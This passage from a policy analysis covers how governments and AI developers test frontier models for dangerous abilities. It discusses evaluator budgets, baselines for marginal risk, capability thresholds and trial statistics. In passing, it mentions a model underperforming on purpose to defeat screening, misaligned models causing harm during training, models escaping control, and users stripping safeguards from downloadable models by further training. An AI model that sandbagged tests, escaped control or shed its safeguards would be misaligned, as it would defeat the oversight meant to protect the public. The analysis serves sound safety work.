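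None of these analyses shows that danger rises evenly across areas, since most of their tests don't measure the ability to cause harm. CSIS expects danger to rise fastest in cybersecurity, where a whole attack can take place online. Correlations between benchmarks still make quick screening more useful. Epoch AI calculates a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The figure is 0.79 within a subject such as coding and 0.68 between subjects, so a broad jump in ability will usually show up on several tests. A narrow jump may not, so every area needs at least some testing of its own.

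### Dividing 100 weeks

The AI Security Institute first runs quick automated tests across many areas, then does more intensive work where the results are concerning or surprising. The example below uses invented numbers to compare this approach with others.

Suppose a government has a list of 12 areas to test in a new model and 100 evaluator-weeks to spend, where an evaluator-week is one person working for a week. The model has a dangerous ability in three of the areas, but nobody knows which three. Spending eight evaluator-weeks on a dangerous area would give a 60% chance of finding the ability, 15 would give 85%, 19 would give 90%, and 25 would give 95%. Screening each area for two evaluator-weeks would be too brief to confirm a dangerous ability, but any given dangerous area would have an 80% chance of ranking among the four most worrying.

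| Plan | Calculation | Expected dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 weeks on each of 12 areas | 3 × (1 − 0.60) | 1.20 |
| 25 weeks on each of four areas chosen in advance, two of them dangerous | 3 − (2 × 0.95) | 1.10 |
| 2 weeks on each of 12 areas (24 in all), then 19 on each of the four most worrying (76) | 3 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) | 0.84 |
| The same screening, then about 15 weeks on each of those four and on one other area chosen at random | 3 − (2.4 × 0.85) − (0.075 × 0.85) | 0.90 |

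Screening followed by deep testing misses 30% fewer dangers than spreading the weeks evenly. The advantage depends on good screening, because testers do no further work on a danger they overlook at that stage. If screening picked out only half of the dangerous areas, the expected number of misses would rise to 1.65, which is worse than an even spread. The two plans miss equally many dangers when screening picks out two-thirds of the dangerous areas. AISI considers it an open question how well quick tests predict the results of slower ones, so a government should find out before relying on them. It could run both kinds on older models and count how often the quick test missed something the slower one found.

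Staged testing also works best when few areas are dangerous. If six of the 12 areas were dangerous, an even spread would miss 2.4 of them on average. Staged testing would also miss 2.4 on average, even if all four areas chosen for deep testing were dangerous, because the other two dangerous areas would get no deep test. As models become dangerous in more areas, testers will have to increase their budget or accept more misses.

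The random check in the last row guards against screening that fails in every area at once, as it might if a model underperformed on purpose. It adds only 0.06 to the expected misses. A single check would rarely find anything, since each area outside the four worrying ones has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous in this example. But over many releases, repeated discoveries in areas that had looked safe would show that the screening was unreliable.

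This arithmetic supports screening a fairly long list of areas and testing only a few deeply. With ten areas, screening would leave 20 weeks for each of the four deep tests, and with 15 it would leave 17.5. If the time were instead split evenly among all areas, going from ten to 15 would cut the time for each from ten weeks to fewer than seven. A longer list brings more false alarms, but a false alarm in screening takes some of the evaluators' time and need not by itself delay a release.

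Threat models can save some of that time. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official worried about software developers attacking the power plants or other critical systems where they work. These developers already know the target and have access to its network, so there is little point in testing whether a model can scout it from outside. Testers could instead spend the weeks on whether the model helps an insider move between computers undetected. In general, Gekker and colleagues would prioritize abilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

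### Access, specialists and secrets

A large budget is of little use if testers don't have enough access to the model. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before release, and that they often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. To use 100 evaluator-weeks in two weeks, a government would need 50 people working at once. In four weeks it would need about 25, who could screen in the first week and test deeply in the other three. But specialists in one area can't simply be moved to another, so if the four most worrying areas all involved hacking, all 25 people would have to be hacking specialists.

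Chan told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary, and testers who depend on a company's goodwill have to avoid upsetting it. A legal right of access would help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for testing during training, since a misaligned model could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Earlier access would also give testers more time, but the model keeps changing during training, and the Frontier Model Forum says methods for inferring a finished model's abilities from an earlier version are not yet reliable. Testers could use early versions to build and adjust their tests, then repeat the most important ones on the final model.

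A laboratory trial doesn't fit into any of these windows. Four people working for a year would use roughly 200 evaluator-weeks, twice the budget in the example, and developers launched four new frontier models while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. METR proposes running such trials separately, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quick tests used at each release still predict what people can do. If a trial revealed a danger, the developer would strengthen the safeguards on models already in use. This might mean accepting a higher risk for some months, and it can't work for models that people have already downloaded, so developers of downloadable models would need the trial evidence before release.

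METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise a trial, a bigger obstacle than money. Expert teams are also harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to design something new. Among the 12 areas, testing whether a model can help an expert make a more dangerous biological agent would therefore take more resources than testing whether it can help a novice make a known one, and organisers would have to start earlier.

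Government testers with access to classified information have to divide the work among agencies, because each holds different parts of that information. CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, develop tests with the defence, energy and health departments, the cybersecurity agency and the national laboratories. It also warns that safe tests cannot fully reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, so even a government would need to state the limits of its results.

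Sharing tests would let developers run more tests with their scarce staff. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and METR suggests that developers pool their contributions. If five developers split the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial, each would pay $380,000. But a shared trial may not show which model caused an effect. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result applies to the three companies' models together. Measuring each model's effect separately would require a group for each model and many more participants.

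Shared questions can also leak into training data, and a flaw in a common test would mislead everyone who used it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes some research on testing as a mutual interest even among competitors, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. Developers and governments could share the results of people who take the tests without AI, since these are expensive to collect and reveal little about any company's model. They could keep the answers and the most effective elicitation methods within a small group of testers.

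## What an increase is measured against

The same test result can be a large increase over one baseline and almost none over another, so a rule about "marked increases" means little without a stated baseline. In the invented example below, 40% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model's help. The table shows how novices do with other kinds of help.

| What the novices use | Share who complete the task | Rise with the new model |
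|---|---|---|
| The same developer's previous model | 34% | 6 points |
| The best model already available | 39% | 1 point |
| A search engine and textbooks | 10% | 30 points |
| The tools of 2021 | 8% | 32 points |

If a marked increase meant ten percentage points, the new model would provide a marked increase over search engines and the tools of 2021, but not over either of the other models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

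All four comparisons can be used to estimate marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how likely they are.

### The developer's previous model

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows what the developer has changed. It is also the easiest comparison to make, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on each. Anthropic's proposal, Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code all use comparisons with earlier models to set when a developer must run new tests or write a new report.

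Measuring an increase against the developer's previous model ignores how capable that model already was. A developer that trails its rivals may double its score and still be behind much of the market, while a slight improvement to a frontier model may produce the most dangerous model in existence. A company releasing its first model has nothing to measure against. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether models used only inside the company count. If they do, a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year, then release it and report no increase over the internal version.

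### The best model already available

Comparing a model with the help an attacker could already get shows what its release adds. Microsoft's framework considers how much a model adds to current tools, including models that anyone can download. The first version of Meta's framework went further, placing a model at its critical level only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this condition would let two companies with equally dangerous models both stay below the critical level, since an attacker without one could use the other.

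The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing downloadable models with both existing tools and companies' closed models. It warns that one comparison at release is not enough. It gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose safeguards users can weaken through further training. If someone gets past those safeguards, the model's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical. The framework therefore recommends explicit triggers for retesting when a model changes.

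The word "available" also needs a definition. An attacker can download a model whose weights are public, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. A model that runs only on its developer's computers may refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can ban the user. Testers who compared only raw ability would count both models as equally available, so they should compare what an attacker could get from each.

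Even a well-defined baseline rises with every release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing new models with existing ones has some value, but warns that this could easily let the total risk grow exponentially. It argues that a downloadable model should not be approved just because it adds little to the previous downloadable release.

### People with ordinary tools

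Comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools measures uplift directly. Of the four comparisons, this one comes closest to answering the question behind a threat model, which is whether AI makes a step easier for a particular kind of person. Under its framework, Amazon looks for "material" uplift over public research and existing tools such as internet search. Google DeepMind measures added harm from misuse against a baseline without generative AI.

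The result depends on who is in the comparison group and what counts as an ordinary tool. A model may seem very helpful when the comparison group is novices with an afternoon and a search engine, but much less so when it is graduates with a month and a library. Search engines now include AI answers, so unless testers switch these off, they may end up comparing one AI model with another. The measured uplift would then shrink even if the new model is just as dangerous.

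For some areas this baseline doesn't exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, since a model can't escape in a world without models. Testers in that area have to compare results with an earlier model or a fixed threshold instead.

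### The world at a fixed date

Measuring against a fixed date means that small improvements add up from one model to the next, and that a rival's careless release can't make the next model look safer. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for its High level in biology, and its own researchers' work in 2024 for its High level in AI research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risks without safeguards.

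The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper after 2021, for example, a comparison with that year would mix the effect of cheaper equipment with the effect of the model. The conditions of 2021 are also hard to recreate. Testers can store an old model and run it again, but people recruited today have learned things since then, and the web has changed. Once every new model is far above the baseline, testers can learn little from the comparison about whether the latest model is more dangerous than the one before it.

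### How current rules choose a baseline

| Source | Key words | What testers compare the model with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | "Materially more capable" | The developer's earlier released models | The developer publishes a report on the model |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" | A fixed description, sometimes with a dated baseline | The developer must have stronger safeguards |
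| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability level" | For misuse, a world without generative AI | The developer reviews the risk and applies safeguards |
| EU Code | "Similarly safe or safer model" | A "safe reference model" | The developer has fewer duties |

Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would compare a new model with every covered model it had already deployed, separately for each of the four risks. The proposal does not define "materially", but a material increase would only require the developer to publish a report, called a system card, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm. The developer would also have to publish a system card if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering changes since the last report and the total risk that remains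 after safeguards.

OpenAI's levels do not depend on how much a model has improved. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Some levels still include a baseline. One way to reach Critical in AI research is to make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. The Critical level for cybersecurity has no baseline, so OpenAI could apply it to Astra without first working out how much better Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol.

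Google DeepMind uses two baselines. A critical capability level describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm, and for misuse the company measures that harm against a world without generative AI. To decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment, however, it compares the update with the last version that had one. The update needs a new assessment if it shows "material increases in performance" or meaningful new abilities, and if the company believes these could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, a condition that leaves a lot to its judgement.

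Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it has warning before a model can reach a critical level between assessments. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but the company should publish each change, because a threshold that keeps rising as models improve gives no warning.

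The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a developer to do less work on a model that closely resembles one already accepted as safe. To serve as a safe reference model for a particular risk, the earlier model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has its report.
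- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think that its risk is unacceptable.

A new model counts as similarly safe or safer than the reference model if it creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, scores no higher on quick benchmarks except within a negligible margin of error, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, but must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk before release, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer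 has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Under this rule, a rival's model doesn't count as a safe reference just because it is on the market and equally capable. The developer would need as much information about it as a full assessment requires, including its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A model released before July 2025, however, can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment.

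### Many small increases

A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor can miss a large increase that builds up over several releases. Suppose a developer's model scores 100 on a measure of dangerous ability, and each of the next ten releases scores 8% higher than the one before. A rule that requires action when a model scores 20% above its predecessor would never apply, but the tenth release would score about 216 (100 × 1.08¹⁰).

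| Rule | Releases that would trigger it |
|---|---|
| 20% above the previous release | None |
| 20% above the starting level | The third and every later one |
| 20% above the last fully tested model | The third, sixth and ninth |
| A fixed threshold of 150 | The sixth and every later one |

A fixed baseline detects the growth at the third release, when the model reaches 126. But every later release then triggers testing too, however small the change, so the baseline can't help decide when another expensive round is worthwhile. Comparing each model with the last fully tested one avoids this, because small gains add up until they justify a full test, and the newly tested model then becomes the baseline. Google DeepMind's rule for updates works this way. The EU Code probably does too, since a reference model approved under it must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped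 parts of the assessment arguably hasn't.

A small change in wording would add the same fix to Anthropic's proposal. As written, the proposal might never require a system card from the developer in the example, because no release is materially better than the one before. If it compared each new model with the last one that had a system card, the third release would need one. The six-monthly risk reports would capture some of the growth anyway. If the ten releases were spread evenly over two years, each report would cover two or three of them, with a combined rise of 17% to 26%.

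Frequent testing doesn't settle when a model has become too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. A developer could run full tests at the third, sixth and ninth releases and decide each time that the latest rise was tolerable. A capability threshold of 150 prevents this, because the sixth release crosses it however tolerable the latest rise seems. But a threshold alone isn't enough, since a model that jumped from 60 to 149 would trigger nothing and leave almost no time to prepare for its successor. It works best to use increases to decide when to test thoroughly and thresholds to decide which safeguards to require.

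Developers can also divide a large improvement into small ones. Five steps of 8% compound to a 47% rise, so a company could avoid a 20% threshold by releasing more often, even unintentionally. The forum post *Marginal Risk is BS* adds that the problem grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and at that pace it would triple within a year. The post raises the possibility of limiting how fast a developer may increase the risk, which would remove the advantage of smaller steps. But a limit on each developer would not control the total, and even a slow rise will eventually reach a dangerous level.

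Percentages also cause problems. Koessler and colleagues argue that rules should state increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. On a test, a model that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled its score, while one that goes from 60% to 70% has improved by only 17%, though it gained ten times as many points. If a model already scores 85%, no successor could trigger a rule that requires a 20% relative improvement, because even a perfect score would be less than 18% higher.

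### When a rival has released an equal model

When anyone can already download a dangerous model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may prevent few attacks. The safeguards also cost the second developer money and may drive its customers to the less careful company. Williams and colleagues accept that relaxing safeguards in such a case seems reasonable, but doubt that the reasoning holds up in practice.

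At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI sets some of the stricter conditions, including that it stay more protective than the other developer. If rivals' models are equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's mark for defining acceptable risk partly because of an earlier version of this provision.

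Anthropic's policy shows how such an exception can widen. In 2023 it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and in consultation with the government. By October 2024 Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the policy's greater transparency but worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

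To use the exception honestly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. All three are hard to show. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, so their models can look less protected than they are.

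Even if the two models are equal, a second unprotected one can add risk. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know about the first model, may find it hard to run, or may get more from using both together. Accidents depend on the number of users, so bad medical advice from a second popular model harms people who never used the first. Each additional model also adds another chance of a disastrous loss of control. If each of ten models had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

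The most serious objection is that every developer could use the same excuse. Suppose five companies have equal models and one of them removes its safeguards. Each of the other four can say, perhaps correctly, that its own safeguards prevent very little, and remove them too. If they all do, no company can fix the problem alone, because the other four models would still be unprotected. Koessler and colleagues describe a version that needs no careless release, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

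Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every operator liable. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

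OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows the decline, but everyone else may still drop close to the level of the least careful company. The EU Code is stricter about safeguards against misuse, since it doesn't accept an unsafe rival as a reference model. But it exempts a model from its security requirements, which protect against theft, if the model is less capable than one anyone can download. This exception is easier to defend, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. "Less capable" should, however, mean less capable in every dangerous area, not just on average.

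A government is better placed than a competing developer to decide whether to relax a rule, because it can ask every company for test results and doesn't gain customers from the decision. It can also deal with the rival's careless release first. If the model runs on the rival's own computers, the government could press the company to add safeguards or withdraw it, and nobody else would need an exception. The case for an exception is strongest once people have downloaded the model, because nobody can recall it.

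## How large an increase counts, and how sure one must be

After choosing a baseline, whoever writes the rule must decide how far above it a result must be to count, and how sure testers must be that the increase is real. Developers often leave this open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Amazon down in 2025 because its policy relied on "material uplift" without defining it. A usable definition needs a number, a unit, and a rule for accounting for chance variation in the results.

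### Four ways to state a rise

Suppose a share p₀ of people complete a task at the baseline and a share p₁ complete it with the new model. The table shows three ways to state the increase when p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 20%.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | 10 percentage points |
| Ratio | p₁ ÷ p₀ | 2 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 2.25 |

In the virus-protocol study in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds compare successes with failures, so a 20% success rate means odds of one to four. Most readers misunderstand odds ratios. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, for example, reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded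 without AI.

| Success without the model | Success with 4.7 times the odds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 7 points | 4.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points | 2.7 |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the plain ratio, partly because it has no unit and so allows comparisons between very different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports its main result as a ratio, with novices using AI 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). But when nobody succeeds without the model, the formula divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That conclusion would be hasty in a small trial. If none of 20 people succeed without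 the model and one of 20 succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, but the finding rests on one person, and the true success rate without the model could be as high as 14%.

A difference in percentage points is easy to convert into a number of people. If 1,000 people try, a rise of ten points means 100 more of them succeed. But this measure can make a rise from a very low baseline look trivial. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one point but produces ten times as many successful attackers. Testers should always publish both success rates so that readers can calculate all three measures.

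When a model works alone, testers can instead measure the length of task it can complete. METR calls this the time horizon: the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]**

Here t is the time a human needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

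A rule might count a doubling of the time horizon as a marked increase, but some doublings are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks. It found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times can also be wrong. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in one of its cyber test sets and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

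### Why points near the top of a scale mislead

A five-point rise on a benchmark can matter far more when it starts from 90% than from 50%, if the model has to perform many steps in a row. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the benchmark score is the chance of success at each step. The whole attack practically never works at 50% or 55% per step, but it works about 12% of the time at 90% (0.90²⁰) and about 36% of the time at 95% (0.95²⁰).

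Scores near the top are also noisy. On a 100-question test, scores of 95% and 98% differ by only three questions, and if a few of the official answers are wrong, a better model may score lower.

Measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete has the same problem once they can do almost every task in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a forum post, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of long tasks, which leaves the upper end especially uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. By November, with much stronger models to test, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant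 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Anyone who defines a marked increase in terms of a particular test should therefore also say what score would show that the test is too easy, and require a harder test before models reach that score.

### How many people a trial needs

Even if a model has no effect, one group in a trial will usually do a little better than the other by luck. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They also want enough participants to have a good chance, conventionally 80%, of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. This chance is called the power of the trial. With these two conventions, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

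**n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²**

where p̄ is the average of p₀ and p₁. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 10% | 20% | About 199 |
| 10% | 15% | About 685 |

The formula squares the difference, so detecting a smaller effect takes a much larger trial. Halving the rise from ten points to five more than triples the number of people needed. A government that sets the threshold at five points would therefore require trials several times larger than any that developers now run.

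Vaccaro and colleagues think 80% power is too low for safety work, because missing a catastrophic danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend 95%, which means replacing 0.84 in the formula with 1.645. Telling 10% from 20% would then take about 329 people per group. To keep trials manageable, researchers would plan them around the smallest effect that matters for safety. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% at 95% power takes about 80 people per group, but a rise from 2% to 10%, which is also fivefold, takes about 226.

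Small studies can't show that a model is safe, but they still have uses. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power matters less when the aim is to describe how people work with a model, although a larger study is more likely to capture the important interactions. A study of ten people might reveal, for example, that novices can't tell when the model is wrong.

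Automated tests need no participants, so testers can run more attempts. The AI Security Institute has published a free tool, optstop, that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. It is sound to stop when the estimate is precise, but not as soon as the result looks reassuring, because a tester who checks often enough will eventually get a reassuring result by luck. Running more attempts also doesn't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as a major source of uncertainty in time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

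### When a trial finds no significant effect

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, in which case about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only five people without AI and four with it succeeded, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

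The confidence interval is much more informative than the word "significant". For the ratio of success rates, it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The same result looks more reassuring as a difference, because the upper end of the interval is only about seven percentage points. A government could have cleared these models if its threshold was a ten-point rise, but not if it was a doubling.

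Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for claims of safety. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside that limit. Suppose the limit is ten percentage points, 10% of people succeed without the model, and the model truly makes no difference. A study would then need about 141 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below the limit. If the model truly adds five points, the study would need about 682 per group.

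### Three rules for acting on an uncertain result

Testers can act when their best estimate of the increase reaches the threshold, when the lower end of the confidence interval does, or when the upper end does. The table compares these three rules for four hypothetical results, with a threshold of ten percentage points, 150 people in each group, and a 10% success rate without the model.

| Success with the model | Estimated rise (95% interval) | Act if the best estimate reaches 10 | Act if the lower bound reaches 10 | Act unless the upper bound is below 10 |
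|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points (−7 to 7) | No | No | No |
| 18% | 8 points (0 to 16) | No | No | Yes |
| 24% | 14 points (6 to 22) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 34% | 24 points (15 to 33) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lower-bound rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, while the upper-bound rule requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. Under the best-estimate rule, neither side has to prove anything, and a model exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of triggering action.

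The choice of rule also affects how large a trial a developer will want to run. With 30 people per group instead of 150, the intervals would be more than twice as wide. Even the 24-point rise in the last row would then no longer trigger action under the lower-bound rule, so a developer could avoid action by running a small trial. Under the upper-bound rule, a small trial couldn't clear even the harmless model in the first row, so the developer would have good reason to pay for a bigger one. This is a strong argument for the upper-bound rule when developers run or fund the trials themselves.

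The three rules can disagree about real models. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about five hours, so a rule based on doubling would have put the line at ten. Opus 4.6's best estimate of 12 hours was above that line and its lower bound of 5.3 hours was well below it. With an upper bound of 66 hours, nobody could have ruled out a thirteenfold increase. (Testers could narrow the range somewhat by comparing the two models task by task, since both attempted the same tasks.)

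OpenAI in effect used the upper-bound rule for Astra when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical level. Karnofsky would apply the same rule after a model passes a limit evaluation. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that developers promise not to train a model further or release it until they have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Because today's safety cases are, as Pistillo concedes, closer to best guesses than to guarantees, a law that required certainty would block every release.

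In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had 527 people with a little scientific training write attack plans, which experts scored without knowing who had used AI. The researchers count uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the rise is statistically significant and equals at least 10% of the measure's range. That means ten points on a scale from 0% to 100%, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both conditions must hold in two comparisons. The first is between people who plan with the model from the start and people who plan without it. The second is between people's own plans before and after they revise them with the model.

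Gupta and colleagues fixed the numbers in this rule in advance, which is a major strength. But requiring both comparisons makes it easier to miss a danger. If each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model that was very useful for writing a first plan but no help in revising one would not count. The comparison of revised plans also has no control group, so some of the improvement may come from having a second day to think.

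How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a danger would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the government should act whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. That favours the upper-bound rule for biological weapons, at least when the required action is more testing or temporary safeguards. The best estimate is enough to decide whether a developer must publish a report. The lower-bound rule is fairer for a fine or a permanent ban, because a mistake there does lasting damage to the developer.

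### False alarms across a long list

Testing more areas produces more false alarms. If each area has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one when ten areas are tested, and about 54% when 15 are. A developer that released four harmless models a year could expect two false alarms a year with ten areas and three with 15.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues use across their measures. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so with ten areas each test must meet a 0.5% standard instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to about 5%. But a trial that had 80% power before the correction has slightly less than 50% after it, so it misses more than half of the real dangers it was designed to find, up from a fifth. Restoring the power would take at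 least 70% more participants in every area.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want lenient corrections, and ask researchers to publish both the corrected and the uncorrected results. Their reasoning suits this problem better than the Bonferroni correction, which is designed mainly to avoid false alarms. A government can also reduce false alarms without a strict correction by repeating any test that raises an alarm, with new participants or tasks, and acting only if both results show a rise. The chance of a false alarm then falls to 0.25% in each area, or about 2.5% across ten. Testers would catch 64% of real dangers with 80% power in each round, and about 90% with 95% power. The extra cost is modest because only areas that raised an alarm need the second round. During the retest, the developer would have to delay the model's release or add temporary safeguards.

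### Tying the line to harm

A ten-point threshold is easy to remember but arbitrary, since nothing ties that number to the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Koessler and colleagues propose working backwards from harm. A government or company would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then model how a capability leads to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

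Other industries have such limits. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

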